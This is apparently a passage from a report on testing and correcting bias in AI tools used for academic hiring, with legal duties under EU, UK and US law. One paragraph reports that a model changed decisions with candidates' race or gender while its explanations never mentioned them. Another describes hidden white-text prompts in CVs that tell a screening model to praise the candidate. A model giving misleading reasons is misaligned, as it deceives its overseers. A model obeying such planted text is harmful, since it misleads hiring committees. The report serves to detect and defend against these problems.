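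They then looked at each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions. By that standard, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data disadvantaged Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Only 0.5% of positions disadvantaged White applicants.

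Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that if software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in an average across jobs.

The study has no information on how good the applicants were, so these gaps don't prove bias. About 60% of applicants hadn't given their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had, so they expect they undercounted the problem. Games also have little in common with publication records, but a university that uses one product in every department could make the same mistake by looking only at the total.

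### When only 60 people apply

Analyzing each position separately worked because the average position had 2,404 applications. Suppose a sociology department has only 60 applicants and shortlists 9 of 30 men and 5 of 30 women. The women's shortlisting rate divided by the men's is 16.7% ÷ 30%, or 0.56, which looks like a large gap. But if the 14 places were assigned at random among the 60 applicants, a split at least this uneven would occur 36% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.36).

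The four-fifths rule is almost useless at this size. A split of eight men and six women gives a ratio of 0.75, so only an exact seven–seven split passes. A department that chose its shortlist at random would fail about 76% of the time.

A p-value of 0.36 doesn't show that the shortlisting was fair, either. If the department's true rates were 30% for men and 16.7% for women, a test on a single search would usually miss the difference. The test would need about 155 men and 155 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

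Pooling several searches by simply adding up the applicants can create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose sociology shortlists 10 of 200 women and 5 of 100 men, while physics shortlists 4 of 20 women and 20 of 100 men. Sociology shortlists 5% of both women and men, and physics shortlists 20% of both. Together they shortlist 6.4% of women and 12.5% of men, a ratio of 0.51, because most of the women but only half of the men applied to sociology, the more competitive search.

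The evaluator can avoid this by comparing applicants only with others in the same search. The expected number of women on each shortlist is its length multiplied by women's share of the applicants. For sociology that is 15 × 200/300 = 10, and for physics it is 24 × 20/120 = 4. The expected total is 14, which is how many women the departments shortlisted.

If the 60-applicant search happened five times with the same result, the shortlists would include 25 women in total instead of the expected 35. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

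Pooling has drawbacks even when the evaluator does it properly. A bias against women in one department can cancel out a bias against men in another, as in the warehouse example. Five searches may also take a department several years, and the vendor will probably have changed its model by then.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't measure whether the system chose the right people. Two other tests take this into account. One compares error rates, such as how often the system misses suitable candidates in each group. The other checks calibration, which means a score has the same meaning for everyone. If 80% of the men who score 0.8 are suitable, 80% of the women who score 0.8 should be too.

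These tests can conflict. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.8 to the applicants it recommends and 0.2 to the rest, and more of the applicants in group A are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 32 |
| Recommended | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable, among those recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Suitable, among the rest | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
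| Suitable applicants missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, but the system misses half of the suitable people in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. It also fails the four-fifths rule, since the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold.

Better software wouldn't fully solve this unless it made no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves it as follows. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable, y the average score of its suitable members and x the average score of the others. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so

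(1 − p)x + py = p

Equal treatment of suitable and unsuitable people would require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

A university therefore has to decide which failure is worse. If the software rejects people without anyone reading their files, missed candidates probably matter most. If a committee reads every file and uses the score as a guide, it matters more that the score means the same for everyone.

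Both tests also require knowing who was suitable, but universities rarely learn how good their rejected applicants were. An expert panel could judge a random sample of all the files without seeing the scores. The panel may have biases of its own, but past hiring decisions are a worse standard, because a system that copied their biases would appear accurate.

### Which variables to hold constant

Evaluators often compare candidates with similar records, for example by controlling for h-index in a statistical model. This can hide the bias they are looking for.

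Suppose 100 men and 100 women have equally good records. In each group, half have a true h-index of 10 and half have 8. The software shortlists everyone with a recorded h-index of at least 10. The database lists 20 of the stronger women at 8 because it lost some of their papers when they changed their surnames. The software therefore shortlists 50 men and 30 women. An evaluator who compares only people with the same recorded h-index will find no gap, because the software shortlists everyone recorded at 10 and nobody recorded at 8.

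The controlled comparison correctly shows that the software treats equal recorded numbers equally, but it can't show whether those numbers are right. Controlling for citations or author position can hide bias in the same way.

Controlling for rank can also hide bias. Suppose earlier panels required 12 good papers to promote a woman to senior lecturer but only eight to promote a man. If a system now recommends 20% of the female senior lecturers and 20% of the male ones for a professorship, it will look fair in a test that controls for rank, even though the women have stronger records.

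Controlling for nothing is no better, as the sociology and physics example shows. The main comparison should usually adjust for things that were fixed before the assessment, such as which search people applied to. Citations, h-index and rank belong in a second comparison. If a gap disappears once the evaluator adds the h-index, the evaluator should check the publication records next.

### A test plan for one university

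A hypothetical university runs 20 searches for lecturers a year, each with about 30 male and 30 female applicants and 14 places on the shortlist. It wants to buy software that scores candidates and summarises their files. Before testing the software, it writes down its main comparisons, the largest difference it will accept and who can cancel the purchase.

1. **Check the records.** The university asks 100 of its own academics to compare the software's list of their publications with their CVs. Half of them have published under more than one name. This finds missing papers, which no name-swapping test can do.

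2. **Swap features.** It prepares 40 test files from different fields, each in eight versions that combine a man's or woman's name, a famous or little-known university, and a career with or without leave. Combining them matters because Howell and colleagues found that gender had more effect at less prestigious universities. With ten runs each, that makes 3,200 runs. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid, these would cost about $3 with GPT-6 Luna or $31 with GPT-6.1 Sol, though long academic CVs would cost more. If the scores were as noisy as Luna's, the margin of error for each of the three features would be about 0.3 points out of 100.

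3. **Test author position.** It takes ten more files from mathematics and economics and changes the surnames so that each candidate moves from first to last in alphabetical lists. Neither the scores nor the description of the candidate's role should change.

4. **Read the summaries.** It keeps one summary of each version from step 2, or 320 in all, and checks them for unsupported claims and omitted facts. Two people rate the tone without seeing names. At three minutes per summary, the rating takes each of them 16 hours.

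5. **Run it in the background for a year.** The software scores all 1,200 applicants, but committees don't see the results. The university treats the top 14 in each search as the software's shortlist and compares men and women within each search. Even with a full year of data, it can reliably detect only a gap of about seven percentage points, such as 27% against 20%. Smaller gaps would require more years or data from other universities.

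6. **Look for missed candidates.** Experts read 200 randomly chosen applications without seeing the scores. If they judge 60 of the applicants suitable, there may be only about 30 of each gender, so this step will reveal only large differences in error rates.

The first four steps could take a few weeks, and if any of them gives a bad result, the university won't need to run the year-long trial. The university should repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White candidates, GPT-4o mini favoured Black candidates and GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither.

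## Correcting biased records, scores and summaries

When a university finds a bias through testing, it has to decide what to change. Some corrections take a few minutes and clearly work, but others reduce one bias and introduce another, so repeating the test after each change is worthwhile.

### Repairing the record

The easiest correction is to let candidates check their records before any software uses them. But candidates have little reason to report mistakes that help them, such as a namesake's papers listed as their own, so the university should ask them to confirm every item and add any that are missing.

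Leave is harder to handle, because disclosing it can correct a calculation but also prejudice a reader. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025), a set of recommendations for astrophysics departments, notes that counting years since the PhD assumes an uninterrupted career, and recommends that committees allow for gaps. Yet the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, cites American evidence that employers penalise a gap for childcare more than a gap for unemployment. In the company's own trial, which covered more than 9,000 real vacancies outside academia, CVs got 14.6% more positive replies when they gave years of experience instead of dates.

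Academics can't hide a gap this way, since every publication has a date. A university could give the dates of leave only to whoever calculates career length and show the committee the result, such as "12 years of research time". But a committee member who notices two years with few publications may then assume a worse reason than parental leave. If the candidate agrees, telling the committee about the leave is probably safer.

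A system should also show missing data as missing. In HexEval, "No records found" would be more accurate than Duarte's 0 out of 100 for knowledge translation. HexEval documents the papers it leaves out of its coherence score, but a committee that looks only at the final chart won't see that. A note beside the score, such as "based on 13 of 22 works", would help members judge how much to trust it. The note wouldn't improve the score itself, and some members may still read missing data as a weakness.

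### Hiding who wrote the work

Rule-based cleaning does little to anonymise a paper. When Qu and Lin checked 100 papers, they found explicit clues to the author in 53% after conversion from PDF, in 52% after rule-based cleaning and in none after an LLM had cleaned the text. With only 100 papers, the true rate after LLM cleaning could still be as high as about 3%.

That check covered only explicit clues. A paper's topic, dataset, style or self-citations can also identify its author. If nine of a paper's 40 references are to the same sociologist, that sociologist probably wrote it. Deleting the references would hide this, but readers could no longer check how the paper builds on earlier work. Specialists in a small field might recognise authors at least as often as GPT-4o mini did in Howell and colleagues' experiment.

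An anonymous résumé can still reveal a candidate's background. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés listing membership of a college's alumni network. The language models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

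The wording of a profile can affect its rating even when it reveals nothing definite about the applicant. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues asked people to rate job applicants' profiles with names and organisations removed. Profiles representing recent migrants, which used less common terms for equivalent experience, scored 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for profiles of long-term residents with non-European names.

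A publication list is even harder to anonymise than a paper, because anyone can find the author by searching for a title. Removing the titles would hide almost everything about what the candidate studies. Half of HexEval's scores also depend on knowing who the person is. Anonymisation is therefore most useful for scoring individual papers, which a university should do before anyone gives the model a CV.

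### Instructions, averages and calibration

Telling a model to ignore race and gender works in simple tests but can fail in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions on real résumés from information technology. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. The differences returned when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture.

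Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and academic hiring is usually at least that selective.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black or female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

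Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a fairness instruction nor a request for reasons reliably reduced gender bias in older models. Asking for reasons also made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone. Newer models may respond better, but a university can't assume an instruction works without testing it with its own prompt and job advert.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not a consistent bias. If the model marks survey research 2 points too low every time, the average will also be 2 points too low.

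Averaging scores from different models helps if their biases differ. If one model marks survey research 2 points too low and another marks it 2 points too high, the errors cancel out. But models seem to share many preferences. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Liu & Wang on LLM Screeners* (2026) describes a test of seven LLM screeners from four vendors on 800 artificial résumés and reports that models from different companies tend to reject the same people.

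Disagreement between models can help a committee decide which files to read most carefully, as long as the committee doesn't treat agreement as proof that a score is right. A prototype described in UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* can run the same CV through models from several companies so that a person can compare the results.

Calibration adjusts a model's scores to match human ones. Adding half a point to every score, or stretching the scale, leaves everyone's rank unchanged. HexEval's calibration can change the ranking because it gives the criteria different weights. In Qu and Lin's test, however, a plain average of the same criteria was better than HexEval's calibration at ranking papers by innovation and contribution.

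The human scores may be biased too. In *The impact of gender on researchers' assessment*, a randomised trial in dentistry, raters scored men's CVs higher than equivalent CVs from women and were nearly 75% more likely to see leadership potential in the men's CVs. A model calibrated to those ratings could learn the same bias.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how a model processes a résumé. An LLM represents text at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

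While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the groups average 2 and 6 along the direction. The midpoint is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves to 4. The rest of the activation stays the same.

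Editing the race and gender directions in four open models usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The researchers found these directions using short invented scenarios that signalled race and gender openly, but the edit also worked on real résumés and reduced the bias linked to colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

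Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence for any correction to a model's race and gender bias, but few universities could use their method now. It requires a model whose internal calculations the university can change, which rules out ordinary commercial chatbots. The study tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most of its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. When LLMs scored papers, the author's university affected the scores more than gender or race did, and someone would have to find and test a separate direction in the model's internal calculations to correct for that.

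### Making summaries harder to distort

The most direct way to prevent omissions is a fixed template that makes the model report the same facts about every candidate, such as the number of works, author positions, main topics and any declared leave. If the template has a line for last-author papers, the summary of Rosa Zamora's file can't leave out that she is last author on all ten papers.

Nghiem and colleagues used a looser template. Changing the applicant's name shifted the share of each kind of task, such as managerial or analytical work, in the summaries' factual sentences by less than two percentage points. They had no summaries written without a template, so it isn't clear how much of this stability the template caused. The evaluative sentence varied more, but a university can leave it out.

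Requiring a source for every claim would catch claims the model made up. If it wrote that Duarte had advised a ministry, it would have no line in her file to cite. But "Duarte has 13 publications" would pass even if the count were wrong, because the database lists 13. Since a source requirement doesn't catch errors in the record itself, candidates should check their records before the model uses them.

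Ordinary code should do any arithmetic, because LLMs can get sums wrong. In the UNU Campus Computing Centre prototype, the LLM extracts facts from a CV and a fixed formula calculates the score. Anyone can inspect the formula, but it could still be unfair. The most detailed version reduces credit for skills that a candidate hasn't used recently, which could penalise someone returning from leave.

A ban on evaluative adjectives is easy to enforce with a word list. It would remove "productive" from Zamora's summary and "modest" from Duarte's. But it wouldn't remove the difference between "the ability to direct staff" and "staff management" in the example from Nghiem and colleagues, because neither phrase contains an evaluative adjective.

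The strongest safeguard is for committee members to read the full file and record their own view before they see the summary. The evidence for this is indirect. Fabris and colleagues found that people chose 27% of their shortlists from the bottom half of a ranked list when full profiles were on the page, and 22% when they had to click for the details. Easy access to full profiles apparently made people rely slightly less on the software's ranking.

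If members read the file first, they also lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save. The summary could still remind them of a file they read two weeks earlier, or help them check whether they missed something.

### Adjusting the ranking

People tend to choose candidates near the top of a list, so fairness-aware ranking moves members of a disadvantaged group up. Fabris and colleagues tested whether this changes who gets shortlisted. They recruited 142 people online to choose candidates for ten jobs. The candidates had European or non-European names, and the two groups were equally suitable by design.

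Each participant saw some lists in order of suitability, some that favoured European candidates and some that favoured non-European ones. The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be shortlisted. The last column covers the conditions in which participants relied most on the order of the list.

| Order of the list | All conditions | Strong reliance on order |
|---|---|---|
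| By suitability | 12% | 19% |
| European candidates favoured | 22% | 41% |
| Non-European candidates favoured | 1% | 2% |

Moving non-European candidates up the ranking almost closed the gap but never reversed it. Ranking European candidates higher gave them a large advantage, even though the difference in visibility between the groups was the same size in both orders. When participants relied less on the order, changing it made little difference. A committee that reads all 60 files may therefore gain little from a fairer ranking.

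The average also hides a difference among non-European candidates. Those who had studied and worked in Europe had an 18% chance of being shortlisted, about the same as European candidates. Recent migrants, with foreign employers and less familiar wording, had a 12% chance. Moving the whole non-European group up would help many people who were not at a disadvantage.

Group-specific adjustment changes the scores or the pass mark for one group, which is illegal in some places. It can also fail to help the people it is meant for. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 women have a recorded h-index of 8 instead of 10 because the database lost their papers. If the university adds the average loss across all 100 women, 0.4 points, to every woman's score, those 20 rise to 8.4 and still miss a pass mark of 10.

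Lowering the women's pass mark to 8 would admit the women whose recorded h-index is 8 only because papers are missing. It would also admit the 50 women whose true h-index is 8, while men with the same h-index would still be rejected. No adjustment based on gender can separate the two groups of women, because their recorded numbers are identical, but restoring the missing papers can.

### Narrative CVs

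In a narrative CV, researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of only listing them. The usual British format has sections on research, the development of other people, the wider research community and society. Candidates can use it to explain a career break or an influential book chapter. *What goes in a funder's Narrative CV?* names the Dutch Research Council, UK Research and Innovation and the US National Institutes of Health among the early adopters.

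Evidence on narrative CVs is scarce. Bordignon, Chaignon and Egret found only seven real experiments with them, and CoARA's *Narrative CV* says that most studies are not controlled trials.

An exception is a randomised trial at the University of Cambridge. *Exploring the use of Résumé for Research and Innovation Narrative CVs*, by Ioppolo, Hampton and colleagues, describes its pilot phase, which covered five real searches for postdoctoral researchers. Panel members first ranked candidates using either a standard or a narrative CV, chosen at random for each candidate, and then ranked them again using both.

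Nine of the 12 panel members interviewed said that relying on narrative CVs alone would not have changed their shortlist. One said it would have, because they had moved a candidate down after the standard CV suggested that the narrative one was exaggerated. Three thought the format helped people with unconventional careers. Candidates and panel members both worried that it favoured good writers, native English speakers and people who are comfortable promoting themselves.

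Later results give some support to those worries. Ciampi (2025), drawing on 16 searches with 184 applicants, says in *Rethinking Academic Recruitment* that the format favours people from a UK or European background. It also takes longer to write and assess, partly because it is unfamiliar. The University of Cambridge's *The effects of Narrative CVs in postdoctoral recruitment* reported after 13 searches that women ranked lower with narrative CVs than with standard ones. These are preliminary results from one university, mostly in the sciences, and they may not apply to lectureships, where applicants have more to write about than new postdocs do. But they are a good reason not to assume that narrative CVs reduce bias.

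DORA (2024), an initiative to reform research assessment, discusses the concern that storytelling skill could become a new source of bias. University of Surrey's *How do researchers write narrative CVs?* adds that language can be especially hard for people whose first language isn't English. An LLM could help them with their English, but if another LLM evaluates the text, their choice of chatbot could affect the score. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the evaluators' preference for certain models' writing doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

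### Reading a few chosen works

Limiting the number of works that count gives researchers less reason to publish a lot, and gives the committee a realistic chance of reading those works. AI has made such limits more urgent by making papers easier to produce. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty, who want committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example by asking them to explain one at a blackboard.

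Some funders and hiring committees already have similar rules. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the German and Dutch research funders judge a track record on a few attached publications, and that the European Research Council allows up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, and used the full publication list only to check that a candidate had enough experience to carry out their plans.

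This would let Duarte choose one of the Portuguese articles that the database missed, and its lack of recorded citations would matter much less. Judging the work may also be fairer to women than judging the person. Gulielmi describes a natural experiment at Canada's health research funder, in which women were at a disadvantage when reviewers assessed the researcher rather than the research. Training reviewers to recognise unconscious bias seemed to correct this.

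The theory faculty's limit applies only to new work, so people with long records from before July 2026 keep that advantage. Reading a paper also doesn't show who did the work. Theorists list authors alphabetically, and Fortnow expects candidates to word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees start judging them. Interview questions about the paper should help with both problems.

The main drawback of reading candidates' work is the time it takes, and the reading may not get done. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates to submit a single paper and is not sure that it always got read. If 60 candidates each submit three works and a committee member spends 40 minutes on each work, the reading takes 120 hours. Reading only the work of 14 shortlisted candidates takes 28 hours, but the committee then needs another way to choose the shortlist. If it uses an h-index or an LLM's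 score, the old biases will determine whose work gets read.

### Duarte's file after the corrections

Suppose the university makes the corrections it can to Duarte's application. It starts with the record, because a summary or score based on the uncorrected record would contain the same errors.

| Part of the file | Before | After | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 13 | 22 | Nothing, if she checks carefully |
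| h-index | 8 | 10 | Six works still have no citation counts |
| Career length | 11 years | 12 years, without leave | Subtracting two years only roughly allows for the effect of leave |
| Knowledge translation | 0 out of 100 | "No records found" | Any influence on schools is still missing |
| LLM scores for papers | Based on papers with her name and CV | Average of several runs on anonymised papers | The model may still mark down survey research or studies of Portugal |
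| AI summary | "Modest output", with an unexplained gap | 22 works, with dates of leave and a source for each fact | The template may not ask about her most important work |
| Committee's reading | Summary first | Three chosen works first | Some members may not read Portuguese |

The first three rows improve the most and need no new AI. Once Duarte supplies her missing works and leave dates, anyone can check them against her publications and employment records.

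Her LLM scores are much harder to correct, because neither hiding her name nor averaging more runs would remove a bias against survey research. The university could leave those scores out, since the committee will have read three of her works.

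## Legal duties and university policies

Some of the corrections to Duarte's file are required by law as well as being good practice. In the EU and the UK, data protection law already lets her see the personal data a university holds about her and get factual mistakes corrected, whether the university's software ranks candidates or only summarises their records. Most of the newer AI rules cover only software that evaluates people, and they vary greatly from place to place.

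### High-risk tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. It classes systems intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or support decisions about promotion as high-risk because such decisions affect people's livelihoods and software can repeat past discrimination. High-risk systems are legal if they meet the act's requirements.

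The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "evaluate" broadly to include a score, ranking or qualitative judgement that appreciably influences the decision, even when people make the final choice. A tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt. The Commission published the draft for comment in May, so the details could change.

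The high-risk duties for recruitment and promotion tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems.

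Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private university could therefore keep using an old, unchanged ranking tool that does not meet the duties, while a public university that counts as a public authority could do so only until that date.

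The act divides the work between the provider, usually the vendor, and the organisation that uses the system.

| The provider must | The university must |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and examine its data for bias | Make sure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to trained people who have the authority to overrule it |
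| Document how the system works and how accurate it is | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Check that the system complies, and register it | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, if it is a public body or provides a public service |
| Explain the system's limitations | Tell candidates, staff and staff representatives that it uses the system |

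The first duty in the right-hand column could matter to Duarte, because a university that scored sociologists of education using a database that lacked most Portuguese journals would struggle to show that its data were representative.

A university also becomes the provider if it builds its own ranking tool, and it may become the provider if staff use a general chatbot to rank applicants, because that changes the system's purpose. Under the amended act, a chatbot company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation, so the university could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

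### Sensitive data for bias tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not special categories, so a university can measure a gender gap under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

Testing for ethnic bias is harder, but the Digital Omnibus has made it easier. The original AI Act let only the providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to organisations that use AI. It has applied since 27 July 2026. The conditions are strict:

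- The test must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
- The university must replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, and limit who has access.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The university must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
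- It must record why it needed the data.

The first condition suggests starting with invented files and changed names, which don't require data on any real applicant's ethnicity. The third could rule out sending applicants' answers to an outside analyst, although a university could still share anonymous group totals. Article 4a permits universities to run these tests but doesn't require them to.

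### Scores that someone else relies on

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or another law authorises it. The person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, unless the authorising law sets its own safeguards.

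Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even when a university committee makes the final choice. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a vendor ranks 60 applicants and the committee reads only the top 14 files, the other 46 have a good argument that the software rejected them. The argument is much weaker if the committee reads every file and often departs from the ranking.

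The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination, and public universities must also consider equality when they adopt a new tool. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The limits remain tighter for decisions based on special-category data.

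### Discrimination law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from intentionally treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex (disparate treatment). It also bans them from using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group (disparate impact), unless they can show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

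Shortlisting candidates by h-index when the index is understated for women who have changed their surnames would be a disparate impact case, because nobody intended to exclude them. An obvious alternative would be to let candidates correct their records. An adverse impact ratio below 0.8 could support such a claim but wouldn't settle it.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI. The practical effect may be limited because, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never sued an employer over its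 use of AI. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a presidential order can't repeal it.

Title VII also limits how a university can correct a bias. Employers may not adjust the results of employment-related tests, or use different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding 0.4 points to every woman's score would therefore be very risky legally, although an h-index may not count as a "test". Restoring missing papers for anyone who reports them avoids the problem because the correction doesn't depend on the researcher's sex.

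EU law also restricts preferences. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), which concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg, the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test case concerns Workday, whose recruitment software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without receiving an offer. In 2024 a court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). If that theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable alongside the university that bought its software.

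Three things happened in 2026:

- In March, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims about age, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
- In June, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.
- On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and to refuse to let others sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes its description of itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

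Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. One allegation is close to Duarte's situation. The plaintiffs say the tools used employment gaps and medical leave, which can reveal a health condition. Workday denies the allegations and says its AI isn't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

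### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces judgement if its output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or overrides people's conclusions. The employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and give candidates ten business days' notice. The audit calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the employer doesn't have to reach any particular ratio. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer applicants' demographic groups, for example from their names.

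California rules in force since 1 October 2025 clarify that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers software that makes or helps people make employment decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results. A university that finds bias and ignores it may therefore be in a worse legal position than before the test.

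Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. The act covers software that materially influences a hiring decision. An employer must tell applicants about the software beforehand and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain its role in the decision. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

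The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply defer to the software. But applicants have no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Duarte could correct the list of 13 works, but probably not an LLM's score of 3.05 for one of them. She would get these rights only after a rejection, when the university may already have appointed someone else. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

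### What universities and research bodies recommend

Under the University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* guidance, staff may use approved AI tools to summarise résumés and compare them with a job's requirements, but must treat the output as advisory and never use it as the basis for eliminating or selecting anyone. They should check each summary against the original application and record their own reasons for a decision. This is general guidance for hiring managers and human resources staff, and it doesn't mention publication records. Staff would find Duarte's nine missing works by checking a summary against the CV, but not by checking it against the database.

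The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) takes a more restrictive position. Its July 2025 report recommends prohibiting AI in hiring, tenure and promotion "without independent verification", according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. This wording might still allow a committee to use AI if it checked every claim. The recommendation is binding only if a university adopts it or a union negotiates it into a contract.

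The EU's guidelines on generative AI in research, which the Commission updated in 2026, are also voluntary. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research*, they now cover AI summaries and document overviews, mainly because these can expose confidential information. The guidelines encourage organisations to tell people when they use such tools. They also warn research funders about hidden prompts, which are instructions concealed in a document to influence an AI. A candidate could hide white text in a CV telling the model to praise them, so universities that use AI summaries need to check for this too.

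Organisations that sign the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) agree not to use journal-based measures such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or researchers. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) sign an agreement to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review central and metrics used to support it, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the h-index. Both texts predate ChatGPT, and neither mentions AI summaries. A CoARA member that replaced expert reading with an LLM's report would still seem to break its commitment, because a model's report is not peer review.

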